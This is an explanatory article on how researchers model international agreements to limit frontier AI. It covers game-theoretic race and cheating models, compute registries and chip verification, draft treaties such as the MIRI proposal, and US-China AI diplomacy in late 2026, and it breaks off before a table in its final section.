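# Modelling International Agreements on Frontier AI: Treaties, Compute Registries and Verification

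## What these models represent and how they differ

An international agreement on frontier AI would commit states to limit the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for instance by capping the computing power used to train them, and to let other states check that they comply. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such agreement, so researchers study hypothetical ones. Some write mathematical games between two countries, some write detailed fictional histories, and others ask people or language models to play the governments and companies involved. Most of this work focuses on the risk that two rival states will race even if both prefer joint restraint, because each fears that the other will cheat.

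### The incentive to cheat

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard representation of this difficulty in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Whatever the other does, each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, but both would serve less time if both kept silent than if both informed.

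In the AI version, two states have promised restraint, and each decides privately whether to keep the promise or to advance. A state does best if it advances while the other holds back, because it then achieves a breakout, a secret advance in capability that the other side fails to answer in time. The second-best outcome is cooperation, in which both hold back. A race, in which both advance, is worse than cooperation because both states bear its costs and dangers and neither gains a secure lead. The worst outcome is to hold back while the other state advances and be left behind. The table below uses illustrative payoffs, numbers that rank the outcomes for each state, of 3 for breakout, 2 for cooperation, 1 for a race and 0 for being left behind. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

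| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 (cooperation) | 0, 3 (A is left behind) |
| **A advances** | 3, 0 (A breaks out) | 1, 1 (race) |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by advancing and 2 by keeping its own. If B advances, A gets 1 by advancing and 0 by keeping its promise. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both advance and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had kept their promises. The argument depends on secrecy, because B cannot react to cheating it does not see.

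States keep many of their promises to each other because they will deal with each other again and can expect retaliation if they cheat. A breakout weakens this protection because, if the cheater gains a lasting advantage, the victim may have no useful way to retaliate by the time it finds out. This makes the response window important, which is the time a state has to detect a violation and act before the violator's lead becomes permanent.

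The ordering is a contestable assumption. A government that thinks a hastily built system might escape its maker's control could rank cooperation above even a successful breakout. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, in which each state is content to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and advances only out of fear. If a government instead thinks a race would be worse than losing, the game is chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not give way. An agreement is much easier to keep in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because the parties need reassurance more than threats.

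Nobody has measured which ordering Washington or Beijing holds, and public statements support different answers. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which fits a high value on breakout. Lonergan also quotes a Chinese government statement that "AI must be kept under human control", which fits a fear of the technology itself. Leaders have reasons to say such things whatever they believe, so neither remark shows which ordering a government holds.

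### Why proposals centre on compute

An agreement has to limit something that outsiders can check. An AI model's capabilities are hard to check because even its developers struggle to establish many of its properties, and current techniques for examining its inner workings are too weak to satisfy a rival. Algorithms and data are also hard to check because anyone can copy them. Most proposals therefore limit compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems.

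The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five arguments for this choice. Compute is necessary because frontier training takes enormous amounts of it; the amount had doubled roughly every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. It is detectable because large clusters of chips occupy large buildings. It is excludable because suppliers can withhold chips, unlike published algorithms. It is also quantifiable. Finally, it is concentrated, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes approximately 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips and only a few companies have the resources to develop frontier systems.

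Quantifiability matters most for the models, and a rough calculation shows what it means. An Nvidia H100, which analysts often use as a common unit, can perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second in a number format common in AI training. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days could perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and in practice perhaps 40% of that, or 3.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the number of days can therefore calculate the maximum size of any training run at the site without seeing the developer's code. The inspector can then compare that maximum with a training threshold, a limit on the total operations allowed in training one model. The calculation does not show what the chips were computing or how good the resulting model is.

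Some of these advantages depend on circumstances that may change. The Board points out that a developer can rent chips in another country, so a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. The US government has already run into this problem, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they may legally buy, as China tries to build its own supply. He thinks they are "probably many years behind". If they catch up, an agreement that relies on monitoring a handful of manufacturers will have to cover more factories, some of them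 controlled by a state with an interest in hiding their output.

Excludability also creates a political problem. Treaty parties could use it to cut off a violator, but the United States can already use it to cut off a competitor, so a Chinese government might reasonably wonder which purpose a chip-tracking scheme would serve.

### Registries, verification and enforcement

A compute registry is an official record of AI chips, their owners, their locations and sometimes their use, though drafts differ on the details. It mainly gives inspectors a record to check their findings against. If they find a large cluster that is missing from the registry, they have evidence of a violation without having to work out what the cluster was doing. A registry can also control access to computing power. In one scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an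 international body before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider confirms the notification before letting the work begin. Chips that a state or company has reported and opened to checking are called declared compute. Inspectors must check that these chips are doing what their owners claim, and must also look for undeclared chips, which a covert project (a secret AI programme in breach of the agreement) would most naturally use.

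Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping to an agreement. It can rely on human auditors, software records that are hard to falsify, devices in or around the chips, or protection for employees who report violations. Enforcement is what the parties do to prevent a violation or respond to one they have detected. They might resume their own development, cut off the violator's supply of chips, or impose sanctions.

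The payoffs above make the difference between the two precise. Suppose B holds back and A considers a covert project. Let *p* be the probability that B detects the project within the response window, and let *F* be the payoff A then receives. A successful breakout is still worth 3 and cooperation 2. The expected payoff from cheating is

*p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × 3,

and A does better by keeping its promise if this is less than 2, which requires *p* > 1 / (3 − *F*). If B's only answer is to start racing, *F* is 1 and the chance of detection has to exceed one half. If B and its allies can also cut off A's chips, so that A ends up as badly off as if it had been left behind, *F* is 0 and a chance above one third is enough. But if B protests and does nothing else, *F* stays at 3, and cheating pays even when detection is certain. Better inspection raises *p*, stronger enforcement lowers *F*, and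 no amount of inspection will make up for a complete lack of response.

Once chance enters the calculation, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their ranking. If breakout is worth 10 instead of 3, and a caught cheater still gets 1, the required chance of detection rises from one half to eight ninths. A modeller who chooses the larger payoff is therefore much more likely to conclude that treaties fail. Good detection also makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. A state that is convinced its rival will cheat still does best by advancing, so mutual racing remains a stable outcome alongside mutual restraint.

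In practice, verification and enforcement can overlap. Future chips might block a prohibited computation as well as report it, though experts disagree about whether hardware could be made secure enough for use between rival states. Verification also carries a risk for the inspected state, because the location and size of a data centre can reveal strategically sensitive information. A government may reject inspections for that reason even if it fully intends to comply. A model in which refusing inspection proves cheating leaves out this case.

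### Four ways of modelling an agreement

Suppose one party to an agreement hides 50,000 undeclared chips in a disguised building. Researchers have four methods for exploring what might follow, and each would handle the hidden site quite differently.

A formal game represents the site as a number, such as the probability *p* above. The modeller lists the players, what each can do, what each can observe and how each values the outcomes, then works out which choices are stable, in the sense that no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. The method's strength is that anyone can inspect the assumptions and change them one at a time. If cooperation collapses when the probability of detection falls below one half, a reader can trace why. But the modeller usually has to invent the payoffs, so even a flawless derivation may tell us little about real states. Simple games also treat a country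 as a single decision-maker, ignoring disagreements between its ministries and companies, and their players can make only the moves that the modeller thought of.

A written scenario uses a story where a formal game uses a probability. Its author decides that an inspector notices an odd electricity bill in March, that the accused government stalls until June, and that its rival resumes training in July. Writing in this much detail forces the author to consider practical questions that a formal game can leave out, such as who has the authority to order a search. A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. Detail can mislead readers because it makes a story feel more probable, even though each added event makes it less probable. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

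In a human tabletop exercise, also called a wargame, people play governments or companies, and a facilitator describes events and rules on the results of their decisions. In this method, the hidden site exists because a player chose to build it, and whether anyone finds it may depend on a dice roll or the facilitator's judgement. Exercises are good at revealing misunderstandings, bluffs, decisions under time pressure and options the organisers had not considered, all of which the other methods tend to leave out. They record how particular people played particular roles under particular rules. A researcher playing a Chinese official does not have the official's knowledge or loyalties, and players don't face real consequences such as losing a war or an election. Running the exercise many times helps to separate recurring patterns from one group's quirks, but it does not remove a bias that all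 the games share, such as a rule that makes AI progress very fast.

Language models can also play the parts of the players. A researcher gives each model a written role, some information and a set of permitted actions, then lets the models negotiate, inspect and cheat. These simulations are inexpensive to repeat, so the researcher can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change only the chance that inspectors find the site. Human exercises rarely allow such controlled comparisons. However, a thousand runs may establish quite accurately how often one model breaks a treaty under one set of instructions without showing whether a government would do the same. The model's choices may reflect its training, the way crises unfold in books and news reports, or the wording of the prompt.

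None of the four methods measures how likely a treaty is. If 30% of the runs in an exercise end in an agreement, readers would need separate evidence that its players, rules and starting conditions resemble the real ones before treating that figure as a forecast. The methods are better suited to conditional questions, such as whether an agreement that holds when detecting a violation takes a month would still hold when it takes a year.

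### US-China talks in late 2026

Actual diplomacy has produced much less than the agreements in these models. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Lonergan regards these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that they include no verification or enforcement. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, but Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*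 (2026) recounts. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific, reporting that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. A compute registry would do little to verify a promise about military command, since the same chips can run a system with or without a person in charge. Neither account mentions a session of the promised dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a note that the dialogue was due that month. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December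 at the G20 summit in Miami.

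## Draft agreements and what their compute registries would record

While diplomats discuss communication channels and testing practices, researchers have drafted agreements that would limit frontier AI directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty in fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, regard superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, potentially for decades. They concede that the political will to sign the treaty does not yet exist and describe its numbers as best guesses.

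### The MIRI draft

Any state could join, but the United States and China would be in charge as the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, which gives each a veto. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

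Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues base their answer on Taiwan's nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

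The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit it calls the Strict Threshold. Below 10²² operations, a developer could train without telling anyone. For a run between those figures, the developer would have to report the plan in advance, open all its code and data to supervised review, and use only techniques from an approved list. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations. Many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them, but the authors think it feasible to stop people from changing them much.

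These limits apply to models well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the Strict Threshold. The threshold is set low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can get from the same compute.

The chip rules follow from the training rules. Any connected or co-located set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would count as a covered cluster and would have to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running continuously at half their theoretical speed would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for a prohibited model.

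Each state would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the Technical Body would have to approve each move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

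Monitoring of new chips would start in the factory and continue until they were installed at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a factory has the capacity it claims and is not producing chips in secret. Member states could normally buy chips from one another, but buying chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, since a factory can keep producing chips for years after its owner has left the treaty. Non-members could not normally buy either chips or chipmaking equipment.

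The draft also provides for continuous checks on how declared chips are used. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference (running a finished model). If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could receive less intrusive checks. That concession would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government might use those sites to hide a covert project.

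These checks concentrate on training because, according to the paper, the models that existed in August 2025 were unlikely to do much to bring superintelligence closer. Models have become far more capable since then. The paper also says that once AI can substantially automate its own development, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

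A fixed training threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in three years' time would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips, but not work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. These research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large research effort, but a few people with ordinary computers might go undetected.

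A party that suspects another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council could then order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these a year. However, the Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not suspend the vote of a member under suspicion, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own soil.

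Neither could block a response. Given credible evidence of a violation, any party could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The party should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it would not need the Executive Council's permission. In the earlier calculation, the veto lowers *p*, the chance of detection in time, and the threat of attack compensates by lowering *F*, the payoff of a cheater who is caught. A strike could leave the cheater worse off than a state that had merely fallen behind. But the threat deters only if the cheater believes it, and striking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. Parties would agree not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, but a government under attack might well break that promise.

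### Other designs for a registry

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not shown it was complying with safeguards for frontier AI. An international agency would set the safeguards and monitor compliance. Only a few countries would have to take part, because the crucial suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

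Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China. Such an agency would be easier to set up, but it would restrain China only by controlling what China can buy. Belfield argues that this leverage lasts because chips become outdated quickly and are hard to stockpile. China's effort to build its own chip supply would weaken that leverage.

The registry could start by giving every advanced chip a unique identity and having as few as six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) report transfers. A later phase would add a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be accountable, so every company in the chain would have a reason to check its customers.

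Belfield expects random audits to be enough, since a frontier training run needs so many chips. How well they work depends on the share of chips missing. If 5% of registered chips have disappeared, a random check of 100 has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.5% have disappeared, which would be 5,000 chips in a registry of a million, the chance falls to 39%.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose two records in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. A supply registry would record manufacturers' production volumes, technical specifications and sales. A chain-of-custody database would track each finished chip by serial number and list its owners, location and declared purpose. Inspectors could compare the two. If factories reported selling 50,000 chips and buyers had registered only 47,000, then 3,000 went missing between the factory and the first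 registered owner. The international body that ran the database might have no formal power over states. It would flag problems, and national authorities would decide whether to refuse export licences, seize shipments or cut off the firmware updates that chips need.

Another proposal would have an independent international non-profit run the register. Buyer and seller would both confirm each sale, and cloud companies would report who rents their chips, since a list of owners would miss those users. A deposit could encourage honesty without a treaty. The manufacturer would pay perhaps 5% of a chip's price on producing it, and the current owner would get the money back in instalments over five years. An owner who never registered would lose the money, and investigators would trace the unclaimed instalments to the last known holder.

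| Design | Who keeps the record | Who can see it | What follows a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | The Coalition Technical Body, from registers that states submit | The United States and China, in full | A request for explanation, a challenge inspection if the Council agrees, then sanctions or Protective Actions |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The participating states, from company reports | The participating states and their auditors | The last recorded holder answers for the chips; a state that breaks the rules loses access to new ones |
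| Supply registry and custody database (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | An international technical body | Regulators and policymakers | Warnings to national authorities, which can investigate, seize chips or restrict trade |
| Non-profit register | An international non-profit organisation | Everyone, by default | A lost deposit, an investigation of the last known owner, and penalties where national law provides them |

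The choice of who sees the record is partly political. The MIRI draft forbids the Technical Body from filtering the information it passes to the United States and China, because each will insist on doing its own analysis. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the same aim in Plan A, a scenario of a US-China agreement in which both countries know where all the chips are. A public register would also let journalists and academics look for errors, but it could help thieves find valuable shipments or alarm a state that discovered how far behind it was.

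### A worked registry balance

A registry becomes useful to an inspector when its entries have to add up. In this example, the numbers are invented and every chip is an H100. A country starts the year with 100,000 registered chips, then produces 30,000, imports 20,000, exports 10,000 and retires 5,000 during the year.

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements = expected stock

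100,000 + 30,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 − 5,000 = 135,000

Inspectors visit every declared site and count 129,000 chips. The shortfall is 6,000, or 4.4% of the expected stock.

The inspectors now know roughly how many chips are unaccounted for, but not why. The chips might be running a covert project. They might also have broken and been scrapped without a certificate, left the country in an unrecorded shipment, or never existed because an importer reported one delivery twice. Under the MIRI draft, the owner might also have sold them in 400 lots of 15, each too small to count as a covered cluster. The draft forbids splitting up clusters to avoid the rules, but it only asks states to make reasonable efforts to track loose chips.

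Serial numbers would help inspectors work out why chips were missing. If all 6,000 missing chips came from one delivery to one company, inspectors would suspect a diversion or a false invoice. If they were scattered across hundreds of sites, breakage and poor bookkeeping would be more likely. Serial numbers would also stop an owner from getting the same chips counted twice by moving them between buildings.

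Inspectors could not dismiss a gap of 4.4% as a rounding error. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the earlier calculation, 6,000 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough to pass the Strict Threshold in under five days.

A perfect match would not rule out hidden chips, because the balance covers only chips that entered the record. Suppose the country's factories made 38,000 chips, reported 30,000 and sent the other 8,000 to a hidden site. The expected stock would still be 135,000, and inspectors at the declared sites could count exactly 135,000. The balance would also miss any chips that the government left out of the opening stock. This is why the MIRI draft combines the register with factory monitoring and a search for existing chips. How often such a search would succeed depends on inspection and intelligence.

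The balance also does not measure how the chips are used. If all 135,000 chips were present and their owner could link them in a single run, they would reach the Strict Threshold in about five hours. A count every 90 days would not detect such a run, because the chips would be in their racks before and after it.

### Recording chips and capping them

Under a registry alone, the country in the example could double its stock to 270,000 chips the following year, provided it registered every new one. If the agreement also capped the stock at 140,000, the country could replace retired chips but add only 5,000 more.

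Declared chips matter to a rival because their owner can expel the inspectors and openly use the chips to train a dangerous model. If that model took 10²⁷ operations to train, 135,000 H100s at the same 40% efficiency would need about seven months, and 270,000 would need half that. Doubling the number of declared chips would therefore shorten the rival's time to respond by more than three months, even if no chips were hidden.

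In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis assessed a possible US chip registration rule and concluded that registration restricts nothing by itself but makes later limits on compute more feasible. Companies might resist a registry for that reason. The group thought the US government could begin with two or three chip sellers, since Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market. Tracking sales between foreign companies would be harder, because the government would have to threaten to exclude them from American supply chains, and allies would probably object.

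Al Ramiah and colleagues treat capping chip production as a separate measure from their two records. Governments would agree on production quotas and license manufacturers to fill them, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled drugs. Belfield's agreement restricts who may acquire advanced chips but does not cap their total number. The MIRI draft requires a cap on training but makes a cap on chips optional. Its Executive Council may limit annual chip production to prevent a build-up, but either member could veto the limit.

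Scher and colleagues considered going further by destroying existing chips and closing the supply chain. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of running today's models, and because they believe monitoring can work. Anyone who doubts that has a reason to prefer the harsher version.

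### How an agreement would end

An agreement that restricts a valuable technology needs some account of when to lift the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the training threshold, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Finke examined past arms-control and environmental agreements, including the NPT and the Paris climate agreement, and found none that spelled out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

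A fixed end date is the simplest option and has good precedent. Everyone can tell when it has arrived, but its arrival doesn't mean that AI has become safer. Developers who expect no renewal can spend the final years preparing to race. The incentive to cheat also grows as the date approaches, because a cheater has less future cooperation to lose.

Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents before lifting the limits. But someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents on purpose, and a clean record under the limits might not predict what would happen without them. Alternatively, a panel of experts could judge whether safety research and society's preparations had advanced far enough. Finke rates such progress as the most accurate guide to the remaining risk, but experts have not agreed on how much would be sufficient, and governments may be reluctant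 to hand the decision to them.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Since an extension would also need their agreement, deadlock would favour any state that wanted the limits to end.

A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave the signatories bound while that country caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

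The MIRI draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that year, the departing state would have to give up or permanently disable all its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A country with a large AI industry would therefore have almost no right to leave. Finke warns that a state with too little freedom under an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. Pressure also has limits against a state determined to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

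Finke's terms don't require a departing state to surrender hardware, so it would keep its chips. If the parties had also adopted the MIRI draft's 90-day register, the remaining parties would have a recent inventory of those chips and four months to decide how to respond.

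## Two-country games of racing and cheating

A treaty's terms matter only while its members prefer keeping it to breaking it. Two formal models published in 2025 cover this choice. In one, two countries such as the United States and China race without an agreement, and in the other, they have signed one and each considers cheating. Both models give the two countries identical payoffs, which leaves out many differences between them but keeps the algebra short enough to check by hand.

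### RAND's race to AGI

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, a US policy research organisation, ask under what conditions two countries would rush to build AGI despite the danger. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

Each country chooses once between a careful baseline strategy and an accelerated one, without seeing the other's choice. The accelerated strategy is faster because it takes resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one country then develops AGI and receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives *B*, which is normally smaller but still positive, since a country can benefit from adopting its rival's technology. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*,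 which is below one half.

Acceleration also causes harm, *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers. Both countries suffer this harm if either accelerates, even if the careful country finishes first, and it is no greater if both accelerate. Country 1 can therefore expect the following payoffs.

| Country 1's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
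|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose the rival stays at baseline. Accelerating raises Country 1's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Call this gain *G*. Accelerating also brings on the cost *c*, so it pays only if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

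Now suppose the rival accelerates. Matching it raises Country 1's chance from *x* to 0.5, which is again worth *G*, and does not add to *c*, which the rival has already imposed on both countries. A country in this model therefore wants to accelerate whenever it expects its rival to. When *G* is larger than *c*, it wants to accelerate in either case, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *G* is smaller than *c*, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, as in the stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues call this case a coordination game.

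The variables have no values in the original model, so the numbers here are invented. Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. Then *G* is 0.25 × 80, or 20, and the result depends on whether *c* is above or below 20.

| Cost of acceleration | Both at baseline | Accelerating alone | Both accelerate | Left at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| *c* = 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

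When the cost is 10, a country gets a higher payoff from accelerating alone (70) than from mutual restraint (60), so both accelerate and get 50 each. When the cost is 30, accelerating alone yields only 50, so neither country has a reason to abandon restraint as long as the other also restrains itself.

The same payoffs determine how much confidence a country needs in its rival. Suppose it thinks the rival will stay at baseline with probability *r*. By staying at baseline too, it gains *c* − *G* if it is right and loses *G* if it is wrong. Restraint has the higher expected payoff when *r*(*c* − *G*) > (1 − *r*)*G*, or *r* > *G*/*c*. When *c* = 30, a country has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will stay at baseline. When *c* = 10, the threshold is 2, so no degree of confidence is enough. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*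 that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

Inspections would be one source of that confidence, but RAND's model includes no inspectors or probability of detection. Abraham and colleagues discuss verification only when discussing the implications of their model, as a way for countries to show that they are cooperating. The model also assumes that somebody will build AGI, so restraint means building it carefully, and *c* measures only the extra danger from hurrying. The MIRI draft is based on the belief that building superintelligence would be disastrous even at a careful pace. RAND's model cannot be used to test such a treaty because it gives countries no option to stop.

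### What repeated decisions change

Governments can revisit a decision to race, so each can threaten to retaliate if the other cheats. In standard game theory, that threat supports cooperation only if nobody knows which round will be the last. If the players know, both cheat in the final round because no punishment can follow. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

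AGI complicates the standard result because its arrival ends the game. In the repeated version of RAND's model, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, *h* (1 − *p* in the original notation). Until then, the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets *C* per round if both stay at baseline and *D* if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets *F*.

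Abraham and colleagues first make each country commit to one strategy until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then stable if

(*h* / (1 − *h*)) × (*G* − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

In the earlier case, *G* is 20 and *c* is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the countries can expect nine rounds without it, and restraint is stable if a country earns at least 1.1 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, they can expect only one such round, and the difference has to exceed 10. Either way, *C* must be larger than *F*. This condition is demanding because a country that accelerates alone would usually expect better products and higher revenue before AGI arrives. If it does earn more that way, a longer wait for AGI makes cheating more attractive.

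The results improve for restraint once countries can react to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country keeps to restraint if

*c* + ((1 − *h*) / *h*) × (*C* − *D*) > *hG* + (1 − *h*)(*F* − *D*).

The left side is what the country saves by not starting a race, namely the cost *c* and the better interim returns of mutual restraint. The right side is what it gains by cheating in the single round before its rival responds. If all the interim returns are equal, the condition simplifies to *c* > *hG*. With *c* at 10 and *G* at 20, restraint holds as long as AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in the round when the country cheats. The same payoffs made a one-off choice a prisoner's dilemma, but the threat of retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation.

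That result holds only if the rival notices the cheating within one round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round and the cheater goes undetected for seven, the chance that AGI arrives first is 52% and the agreement fails. The model also makes the agreement look easier to sustain by keeping *h* the same whatever the countries do. In the model, acceleration changes who gets AGI and how dangerous it is, but not when it arrives. A real crash programme would presumably bring the date forward and leave the other side less time to react.

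### An agreement backed by guarantees in the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes a short model of cheating on an existing agreement. The report, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, is about a proposal to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to an outsider what the chip had been doing, or stop the chip from running forbidden work. Rival blocs that didn't trust any common design might install two such processors, one made by each bloc, and have the chip lock if the processors' outputs differed.

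The model has two players who both benefit from an agreement, and the value of keeping it is set at 1. Three quantities then decide whether one of them cheats:

- *U*(*W*) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe, so a value of 2 means that a state prizes dominance twice as highly as the agreement.
- *P*(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as loss of control over AI or a destructive war.
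- *P*(*W* | *D*) is the probability that the state which defects first goes on to win the race that follows.

Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. A defector therefore gets something only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins, and its expected payoff is *U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W* | *D*). It defects if this is greater than 1, or in other words if

*P*(*W* | *D*) > 1 / (*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom))).

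Aarne and Petrie's example sets *U*(*W*) at 1.5 and *P*(doom) at 0.1, so cheating makes sense only if a state puts its chance of winning above 1/1.35, or about 74%. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%, and they assume the risk would be higher without coordination. The figure of 1.5 has less support. They reason that *U*(*W*) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that values resources in proportion to their quantity and near 1 for a state content with what it has, and they consider 1.5 a reasonable balance.

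The choice matters a great deal. The next table gives the chance of winning above which a state would defect.

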